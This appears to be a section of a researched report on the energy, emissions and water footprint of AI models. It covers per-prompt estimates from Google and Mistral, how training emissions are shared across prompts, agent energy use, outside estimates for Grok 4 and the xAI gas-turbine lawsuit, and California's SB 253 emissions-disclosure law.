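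The best-known critics were Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the GPT-3 water study, and de Vries, who now uses the name de Vries-Gao. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports several of their objections: that Google compared its median with their averages, did not explain how long its prompts were, left out images and video, and used market-based emissions.

Some of these objections can be tested with Google's paper, which gives both a market-based carbon factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and a location-based one of 345. The Decoder highlighted this nearly fourfold gap. With the location-based factor, the median prompt emits about 0.09 g instead of 0.03 g. Both figures include 0.01 g for hardware.

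The sharpest dispute was over water. Google's figure of 0.26 mL per prompt covers only cooling, yet the company compared it with older estimates of 45 to 50 mL that also included water used to generate electricity. Ren was right to call this misleading. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* also reports Ren's argument that counting this indirect water brings a prompt to 50 mL. Google's data do not support that for Gemini. At the average US water use for power generation, the 0.24 Wh used by a prompt adds about 0.75 mL, for a total of roughly 1 mL. The 50 mL figure was the top of the range for GPT-3, a much older model.

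Google called the Riverside research "flawed" and said that general assumptions are suitable for high-level estimates but hinder precise comparisons. Masley complained in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that an article about the dispute repeated the critics' accusations without giving an alternative number. The complaint is fair for carbon and water, since anyone can make those corrections quickly. The critics have a stronger case about the missing average, which only Google can supply.

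### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

Mistral's study is the broadest of the three. It counts hardware manufacturing and all the electricity used, with the electricity's emissions based on the local grid's carbon intensity. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study for Mistral with support from ADEME, France's ecological transition agency, and followed AFNOR's framework for frugal AI. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

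Mistral AI reports that training Large 2 and 18 months of use, up to January 2025, together caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2e emissions, used 281,000 cubic metres of water, and depleted resources equal to 660 kg of antimony. Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months presumably include development or earlier models. The company's figures per response cover only the added impact of answering, not training.

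On the published figures, a Mistral response emits 38 times as much as Google's median prompt, but about 12 times as much if both use location-based accounting. Much of the remaining gap may come from differences between the models. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* lists Large 2 at 123 billion parameters, and Mistral found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to a model's size. Google says its Gemini models activate only a small part of the network for each prompt. Without figures for Mistral's electricity use and the length of Google's answers, nobody can separate these causes properly.

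The hardware part is also approximate. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* says that manufacturing causes a significant share of the footprint but that chipmakers had published too little data to measure it precisely.

### Adding training to each prompt

A full footprint per prompt would include a share of the emissions from training. In principle, the calculation is a simple division:

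*Training share per request = total training emissions ÷ all requests over the model's life*

*Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues at Amazon, explains why neither number is easy to find. Developers have no agreed list of what counts as training, and that choice alone can change BLOOM's total fivefold. A request is also a poor unit, because sorting one email and holding a 4,000-token conversation both count as one. The number of future requests is the hardest to estimate, since it depends on how popular the model becomes and when a better one replaces it. The models listed in the paper stayed in service for 13 to 25 months. Nobody can count the requests made to an open model like Llama.

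Take a model whose final run used 45,000 MWh, the amount Bashir and colleagues assume for a leading model. Suppose each answer uses 0.34 Wh, and the developer has two forecasts of lifetime use:

| | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Time in service | 13 months | 25 months |
| Lifetime requests | 40 billion | 760 billion |
| Final run, per request | 1.14 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
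| Training's share of the total | 77% | 15% |
| Training's share if development makes it five times as large | 94% | 47% |

The training run is the same in both columns, but the share assigned to each request differs 19-fold. A developer could publish either figure on release day without saying anything false. Bashir and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a cautious forecast, revising it each quarter or year, and correcting the published figures when the model retires. This is sensible, but the final footprint of a prompt may not be known until two years after someone sends it.

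Whether energy per prompt should include training depends on the question. A user deciding whether to send one more prompt needs only the energy for answering it, because that prompt does not make the developer train the model again. An assessment of the harm caused by the whole product must include training, because the developer trained the model to sell those answers.

A later Epoch AI article, Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, including part of the energy for developing the model. At that rate, an American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) similarly concludes that chatbots are a small part of most people's footprint. That conclusion holds for ordinary chat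 under any of the corrections above.

### Reasoning models and agents

Later work supports the low figures for chat. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient commercial use. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Five of them, for ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini answers or similar services, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Other tasks use far more:

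| Task | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |

The figures below the first row are much less certain. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study, and the agent figure comes from one person's logs. Bahi found per-query disclosures only from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and found no measurements from any provider for its leading agents or video models.

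*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured open models and found that solving problems with reasoning switched on used 25 times as much energy per response as conversation, on average across the models. The answers were longer, and each token also took more energy because the chips could handle fewer long answers at once. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if 10% of requests needed long reasoning, a service's total energy use would more than double.

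Agents use more energy per prompt because one instruction can trigger dozens of model calls. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier text that the model reread at each step, and only 0.4% were text it wrote.

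Anthropic has published no energy figures, so Hausfather had to use other people's estimates to convert tokens into electricity use. The largest uncertainty was the energy used to reread text already processed, which he assumed was 10% of the energy needed to process new text, the same ratio as Anthropic's prices. He got 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. He describes this as roughly 600 times Google's figure for a median chat prompt, though his own figure is an average. He is also a heavy user. Another programmer's typical session, which can include many prompts, used an estimated 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for his.

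Fast Company Middle East reported his result as 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt, a thousand times too high. An American household uses about that much electricity in five days.

Laboratory tests show that an agent's energy use depends heavily on its set-up. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent used its tools. A commercial service can fill those gaps with other users' requests, so 63 is closer to a worst case than a typical value. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use on software tasks generally rose with the complexity of the agent system. The multi-agent version never used the least energy, though it did best at finding security flaws. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*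 (November 2026) described the energy use of agents as "largely unexplored" and suggested measuring energy per successful task.

### The balance between training and inference

Little public data supports the common assumption that inference now uses far more energy than training. Google reported that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. No large developer seems to have published a comparable split since.

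Estimates differ on how quickly the energy ChatGPT uses to answer requests exceeds the energy used in training. By de Vries's figures, answering requests in early 2023 used as much electricity every two to three days as training GPT-3 had used in total. If each request had used a tenth as much energy, reaching that total would have taken about three weeks. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimated that training drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, while answering a billion messages a day drew about 12.5 megawatts. At that volume, inference would use more energy than the final training run after five or six months. If including development made the training total five times as large, as it roughly did for Olmo 3, inference would take two years or more to exceed it, and some models are retired before then.

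Mistral has the data to settle the question for one model but treats disclosing the ratio as optional. Its published numbers still put an upper limit on emissions from use. Each response accounts for 0.16 mg of resource depletion, so the 660 kg total allows for at most about 4.1 billion such responses. At 1.14 g each, they would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the 20,400-tonne total. Training and development would then account for most of Large 2's emissions. This assumes that all use of the model had the same mix of impacts as a Le Chat response, which may not hold for customers who ran it elsewhere.

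Agents could quickly shift the balance between training and inference energy. The final training run in the example uses 45,000 MWh, as much as about 132 billion chat answers but only 300 million agent tasks at 150 Wh each. At 10 million tasks a day, agents would use that much in a month. Bahi calculates that a billion people each giving agents ten tasks a day would require about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power projected for all the world's data centers in 2026. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it applies one heavy user's habits to an eighth of humanity. A billion chat answers a day need only about 14 megawatts.

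## Outside estimates of Grok 4 and the gas turbines at its data center

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has not published the energy use or emissions of Grok 4, the language model it released in July 2025. Two outside estimates put the emissions from training it at 72,816 tonnes of CO2e and about 154,000 tonnes. Both seem to start from the same number of GPU-hours, so most of the gap comes from what they assume about the servers and the electricity. Much of that electricity probably came from gas turbines beside the data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Turbines like these also pollute the local air, and xAI is defending a lawsuit over dozens of them at a newer site nearby.

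### From operations to tonnes

When a developer publishes neither GPU-hours nor electricity use, outsiders start by estimating the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how Epoch AI does this. If the model's size and the amount of training text are known, Epoch AI can calculate the total at roughly six operations per parameter for each token. It can also estimate the total from which chips the developer used and how the developer used them. If neither method is possible, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training computation is known.

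The next step is to divide by the speed of the chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, but in a real run the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Engineers call the share of the top speed that a run achieves its utilisation. For a run of 10²⁶ operations at 35% utilisation, with Olmo 3's values for power, server overhead, PUE and the grid, the calculation is:

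*10²⁶ operations ÷ (989 trillion per second × 35%) = about 80 million GPU-hours*

*80 million GPU-hours × 0.6 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 = about 100 GWh*

*100 GWh × 0.332 kg per kWh = about 33,000 tonnes*

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test of the first step because Meta published its GPU-hours. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% utilisation, that comes to 30.4 million GPU-hours, and Meta reported 30.84 million. So the method works well when the model's size, training text and chip are all public, but companies keep at least one of these secret for most leading commercial models.

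The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Lower-emission case | Higher-emission case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵: 10,000 t | 3 × 10²⁶: 100,000 t |
| Utilisation | 35% | 50%: 23,000 t | 25%: 47,000 t |
| Power per GPU | 600 W | 500 W: 28,000 t | 700 W: 39,000 t |
| Server overhead | 1.74 | 1.5: 29,000 t | 2.03: 39,000 t |
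| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1: 31,000 t | 1.52: 42,000 t |
| Carbon intensity | 0.332 kg/kWh | Vermont, 0.024: 2,400 t | West Virginia, 0.893: 90,000 t |

Location again makes the largest difference, but an outsider who knew it exactly could still be far off. If errors in the other five inputs all pushed the estimate in the same direction, it could be anywhere from about 4,600 to 240,000 tonnes. Some of these errors usually cancel out, so the realistic range is narrower, but a single number without a range still deserves little trust.

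### Why the two Grok 4 estimates differ

Epoch AI put Grok 4's training at 246 million GPU-hours. It based this on what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It took the H100's rated 700 watts, assumed that the average draw was about three quarters of the peak, and used a factor of 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment:

*246 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 75% × 2.03 × 1.2 = about 315 GWh*

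*315 GWh × 0.49 kg per kWh = about 154,000 tonnes*

Epoch AI rounds the electricity to 310 GWh. The 0.49 kg figure is for natural gas, because mobile gas turbines appear to have been the main source of power during the training. The GPU-hours are the weakest input. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates of the operations and hours are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

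The AI Index gives 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4 and 59,200 for Grok 3. Divided by 246 million and 200 million GPU-hours respectively, both figures come to exactly 0.296 kg per GPU-hour, so Stanford HAI seems to have applied a single emission rate to Epoch AI's GPU-hours. A chip at its rated 700 watts, a PUE of 1.1 and the average American grid at 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour would produce almost exactly that rate, with nothing added for the rest of the server. This is a reconstruction, but it would account for the whole gap between the AI Index and Epoch AI estimates, because Epoch AI's method uses 1.66 times as much electricity per GPU-hour and assumes 1.27 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour.

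| Assumptions for 246 million GPU-hours | Emissions per GPU-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | 0.296 kg | 72,816 t |
| Olmo 3's power and grid values | 0.416 kg | about 102,000 t |
| Epoch AI | 0.627 kg | about 154,000 t |

Epoch AI's figure is the better of the two, because servers need more than GPUs and a national grid average is a poor guide to a site that burns its own gas. The AI Index's figure has probably reached more readers, since it appears in the chapter's highlights. The chapter also describes the 72,816 tonnes as more than an average car's lifetime emissions, which is a considerable understatement. Using the 2019 claim's figure for a car's lifetime emissions, the AI Index's estimate equals about 1,300 cars and Epoch AI's about 2,700.

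Epoch AI's own comparison can mislead in a different way. It equates the energy used to train Grok 4 with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans, but it counts each person's share of all US energy use, including fuel for vehicles and factories. 310 GWh would meet the household electricity needs of about 28,000 American homes for a year.

Both estimates cover only the final version of the model, not the experiments that led to it. Making the hardware would add about 3,200 tonnes at the Olmo 3 rate, or 2% of Epoch AI's total.

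Epoch AI also estimates that the training consumed about 750 million litres of water. It calculated three quarters of this using a general average for data centers, 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, rather than information about the Memphis site.

### Anthropic's statement about its own models

Outsiders can also overestimate the number of operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

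*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the limit covers post-training as well as pretraining. With the inputs used above, a final run below the limit would emit less than 33,000 tonnes. But Anthropic has not said which chips it used for each model, how busy they were or where they ran, and at 10²⁶ operations the choice of grid alone could put the figure between 2,400 and 90,000 tonnes. Much of the work in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was generating answers, which usually keeps a chip far below its top speed. A model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning could therefore use much more electricity than an estimate based on its operations and 35% utilisation would suggest.

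Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator replying to backslashN, had assumed that an Opus 4 model, from Anthropic's larger Claude series, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Within a day, after the announcement, Nesov lowered the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s. It fell by less than the operations estimate because Nesov now also assumes that Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which an H100 runs at about half the speed. An error in the operations therefore carries over only partly to the energy estimate if the estimator also had the format wrong. Nesov also pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10²⁶.

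Kaplan's statement is a good reason to distrust estimates based on benchmark scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, although they were nearly identical on its measure of pretraining. Better methods and reinforcement learning had improved the models. Anyone who estimated the size of the pretraining runs from these scores would have concluded that the runs had grown, when they may not have.

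It is weaker evidence about Grok 4, because Epoch AI did not base its Grok 4 estimate on benchmark scores, and Anthropic and xAI may train very differently. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', though it cannot see their data, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure of 246 million GPU-hours could still be too high, but only xAI can confirm that.

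### CLEER and the energy of closed models

Outsiders face a similar problem with inference. In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a method called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, co-wrote the 2025 study that traced how the "five cars" claim spread.

CLEER starts with open models, which anyone can run and measure. It tests more than 20 of them, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs with different hardware and numbers of simultaneous users. It then matches each closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance, and uses their measured power curves to estimate a likely range for the closed model's energy use. Google serves Gemini on its own TPUs, which outsiders cannot meter, so the Gemini estimates start from Google's published figure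 for accelerator energy.

Estimated energy for the same task varied more than 30-fold between models. The most capable models from each company used nearly four times as much on average as the lighter ones. The cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one comparison in five, so price was an unreliable guide to energy use. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much.

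Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* found no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use, whereas Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Both results can be true because CLEER gives every model the same number of tokens to process, while Google's median can fall when a lighter model takes over ordinary prompts.

The main weakness is the matching, because a closed model may answer quickly either because it is small or because the company runs it on more or faster chips, and these use different amounts of energy. The researchers calibrate their estimates against the companies' disclosures, but there are very few. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News (*Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026) that if the developers think the estimates are wrong, he hopes they will "prove it with some actual data." CLEER is probably more useful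 for comparing models than for adding up a company's emissions.

The dashboard's carbon figures assume by default that the data center burns gas on site, emitting 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, and has a PUE of 1.45. Emissions from electricity would be less than half as high with a PUE of 1.2 on an average American grid, which emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. The default is too high for most data centers but may be about right for one like xAI's.

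### Why grid averages miss on-site gas

Colossus, the Memphis data center where xAI trained Grok 4, needed power faster than the local grid could supply it, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Epoch AI's emissions figure of 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour is a common life-cycle value for gas plants, including fuel supply. It fits efficient plants that use the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity. Small mobile turbines usually waste that heat, so they burn more gas per kilowatt-hour. At CLEER's figure of 0.64 kg, training Grok 4 would have emitted about 201,000 tonnes. But some of the electricity may have come from the grid. If half came from the grid at 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour and the rest from turbines at 0.49 kg, the total would be about 132,000 tonnes.

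An estimate that applied the American grid average to all the electricity would give about 110,000 tonnes. That average covers only power stations that feed the grid, whereas the on-site turbines supply the servers directly. The gas burned at the data center therefore doesn't affect local or national averages, and an outsider who looks up Tennessee's carbon intensity learns little about the run's emissions.

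In corporate emissions accounting, the turbines' exhaust counts as Scope 1 for whoever runs them. Meta used clean-energy certificates to report zero emissions for Llama, but xAI could not do the same if it runs the turbines, because certificates apply only to purchased electricity. If a contractor runs them and sells the power, the contractor reports the emissions as Scope 1 and the data center's operator reports them as Scope 2. Emissions from producing and transporting the gas are Scope 3 for the turbines' operator, and methane leaks can make them a substantial part of the climate impact.

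### The turbines, the permits and the lawsuit

In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local groups, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the Memphis site. xAI had no air permit for any of them at the time. The county health department said that turbines in one place for less than a year did not need a permit. In July 2025, it issued a permit for 15 turbines. xAI said that it was complying with the law and that the permitted turbines would have modern emission controls.

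Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood near the site, complained about the smell and feared more asthma in an area that already had heavy industry. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants measured. The law center objected that the tests left out ozone, which forms downwind from turbine exhaust. Brief tests can rule out acute danger on the days they cover, but are weak evidence about a year of exposure.

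The current lawsuit concerns a different site. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* describes it as a challenge to dozens of turbines that power Colossus 2, xAI's newer data center. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI installed and ran them without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. The case therefore cannot decide whether the turbines used for Grok 4 were legal, but it depends on a similar argument about whether turbines on trailers need a permit.

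The federal government has taken xAI's side. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, as Moon (2026) reported in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*. The department claimed the power to end a suit that private citizens had brought under the Act. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but rejected that claim, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls citizen suits an essential backstop when regulators fail to act. Earthjustice is an environmental law group on the NAACP's side, but its description fits this case because the federal government is trying to stop enforcement. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration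 that the department can end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

On October 30, Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Brown found that the plaintiffs had standing and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The permit rules at issue apply to stationary sources. If putting a power plant on trailers made it a mobile source, a company could run it for months without the review that a permanent plant of the same size would face. In a separate attempt to pause the case, xAI had told an appeals court that the American military relies on Grok for targeting.

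Brown has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports only that the case will go ahead.

### Local pollution and its health costs

The Southaven facility allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.) These figures are not measurements from the exhaust stacks. Air permits generally depend on what a plant could emit at full output all year, and if the figures were calculated that way, actual emissions would be lower.

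Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and react in the air to form ozone and fine particles, which contribute to asthma attacks, heart disease and early deaths. Formaldehyde can cause cancer. These pollutants do more harm when more people live downwind, whereas CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Moving a turbine from a remote gas field to the edge of a city can therefore make many more people ill without changing its carbon footprint.

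The best-known estimate of what this harm costs is *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Han, Ren and three colleagues, some of whom also worked on the GPT-3 water estimate. It estimates that air pollution linked to American data centers could cost the public more than $20 billion a year by 2030, and calculates that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 can produce as much air pollution as 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York.

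They estimate the pollution from power stations, backup generators and chip factories, then use COBRA, a screening model from the Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate how it spreads from county to county. COBRA converts the extra exposure into illnesses and early deaths and assigns a dollar value to each. Early deaths account for most of the dollar total in such estimates, so changing the value assigned to each death can change the total a great deal without changing the number of people who get sick.

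The emissions are uncertain too. For Virginia's backup diesel generators, Han and colleagues assumed that data centers emit 10% of what their permits allow, which gave a health cost of $220 million to $300 million a year. If the true share is 3%, the cost falls by about 70%. For grid electricity, the estimate depends on which power stations supply the data centers and how quickly those stations become cleaner. The forecast for 2030 also depends on how much electricity data centers are projected to use.

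On-site turbines remove one of these uncertainties, because nobody has to guess which power station supplied the electricity. But COBRA estimates harm by county, which is too coarse to show the harm to a neighbourhood a few kilometres from the exhaust. Estimating the harm in Boxtown or Southaven would take hourly records of the turbines' output, measurements from their stacks, a local wind model and at least a year of air monitoring.

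## What California and the EU make AI developers report

California requires large companies, including AI developers, to report emissions each year from the fuel they burn and the electricity they buy. The first reports under the law, SB 253, were due on November 10, 2026. The day before, a federal appeals court declined to block them, but it blocked a requirement to start reporting suppliers' emissions in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they may be able to leave most of their emissions out of the mandatory reports. Neither seems to have published a figure yet. An EU directive would make both companies report all their emissions by 2029, but as company totals, which don't show the emissions from training any one model.

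### Disclosure before the laws

Luccioni and colleagues checked what developers had published about 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy or emissions, even as a rough estimate, and as indirect if the developer released the model or reported how much computation its training used, which lets outsiders estimate the footprint.

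From 2010 to 2018, no developers directly disclosed their models' environmental footprint, and only 17% of models came with enough information for outsiders to estimate it. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% of models in 2022, the year BLOOM was released. It then fell as more developers released closed, commercial models, and by early 2025 most new models came with no information outsiders could use for an estimate.

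The models people use most are no better documented. OpenRouter passes programmers' requests on to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text it handled went through models with no disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. Only one of its 20 most popular models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct disclosure.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. Three of the questions cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, answered all three, and Meta gave its emissions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the other ten answered none: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral had published a life-cycle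 assessment of Large 2, but got no credit for it because the index scores one model per company and had scored a different one.

A year earlier, AI21 Labs had reported 570 to 760 MWh and 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2e. The carbon range is wide enough to include both almost carbon-free electricity and the American average. When the company stopped publishing, losing the energy figure mattered much more than losing the carbon figure.

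The index didn't ask for much. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which holds the questions and Anthropic's answers, includes an invented example of an acceptable reply:

*5 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per MWh = about 13,000 MWh*

*13,000 MWh × 0.375 tonnes per MWh = about 5,000 tonnes*

A developer could round the energy to 10,000 MWh and still earn the point on the index, although the inputs used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations would give about 50,000 MWh for this run. A developer could also earn the point by explaining that its cloud provider held the data. Ten companies gave neither an estimate nor that explanation.

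### The reasons for silence

Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding its energy, carbon and water figures. It said the information is proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Wan and colleagues suspect that many companies see their investment in computing as a core advantage over rivals. They note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing.

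The argument has some force, because a competitor who learned that a training run took 50,000 MWh could estimate the number of operations to within a factor of two or three. But Anthropic's statement about the 10²⁶ operations already gives rivals a rough idea of its models' scale, and a company's total emissions for a year reveal little about any single run. Luccioni and colleagues point out that food companies also compete, yet they have to list their ingredients. An energy figure doesn't reveal how a model was trained, just as an ingredient list doesn't reveal the recipe.

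Ten other companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part in the index. One said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and another said its team was too busy. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the high scores of IBM and Writer, which also sell to businesses, though both have less to keep secret than the leading labs. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run.

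A simpler explanation is that few people with power over the companies were asking for disclosure. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that funds with environmental or social themes attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its own climate disclosure rules. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in 2026. Its filing listed water scarcity as a risk but didn't address emissions, and investors didn't seem to mind. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss such a risk if neither the law nor its shareholders require it.

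### Who has to report under SB 253

California's governor signed SB 253 in 2023, along with SB 261, a law on climate-related financial risks. No other state had required such disclosures before, according to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that SB 253 applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It covers both private and listed companies and includes their emissions outside the state. Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) puts the number of companies at about 2,500.

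The law required companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in 2026 and Scope 3 emissions starting in 2027. The state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board, adopted detailed rules in February 2026. In June, it moved the first deadline from August 10 to November 10, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*.

The first round of reports may have gaps. Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Pauses California's SB 261* reported that the regulator's November 2025 guidance let companies that had not been collecting data send a letter instead of figures. If the final rules kept that option, a company could have met the deadline without reporting any emissions.

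Even a complete report gives only company-wide totals. Eric Masanet, whose work on data center water appears above, told Marketplace that almost no technology company's report has a "line item for AI". A total for Google or Microsoft combines training runs with email, video and everything else in their data centers. This mixing matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, since nearly everything they do is AI.

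### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing mainly that the two laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On November 9, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on whether to block the laws while the case continues.

The outcome depended on whether the judges saw the reports as commercial speech, which gets less protection. A rule about commercial speech must pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest. Most other compelled speech gets strict scrutiny, so the state needs a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

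| | Scope 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of speech | Commercial | Noncommercial |
| Test | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Use to investors | High emissions can signal a risk of lower returns | Link to investment decisions too remote |
| Evidence that reporting cuts emissions | Studies showing cuts of about 7% to 8% | None from the state |
| Result | Reporting goes ahead | Blocked for now |

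Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". Companies only have to state facts about their own operations, not accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The business groups had argued that California could have limited the law to listed companies or made its own estimates. The majority rejected both arguments for Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

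The judges did not accept California's further argument that those reports would counter misleading green advertising. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges found too little evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

The majority's main concern about Scope 3 was accuracy. The data belong to other companies, so a reporting company has to collect them from its suppliers or use industry averages. The judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates.

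Those alternatives have not worked well for AI. Only three of the 13 companies in Stanford's index voluntarily reported environmental figures. Outside estimates for Grok 4 differ by a factor of two and rely on guesses for the most important input. However, the ruling covers every kind of business, and nothing in the published accounts of it suggests that the judges considered AI in particular.

The judges also found SB 261 probably unconstitutional because it makes companies predict how future laws, lawsuits and climate policy will affect them. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part.

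The ruling decides only who is likely to win, and the losing side could still seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, California would probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports as well.

### How rented computing can drop out of the reports

Raimonde and Maxwell noted in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic rent data center capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. The two developers might therefore count the emissions from that capacity as supply chain emissions (Scope 3), which at the time would have delayed most of their reporting by a year. After the ruling, California has no date on which it can require Scope 3 figures.

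The rented share is large. Epoch AI says OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing in 2024. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft.

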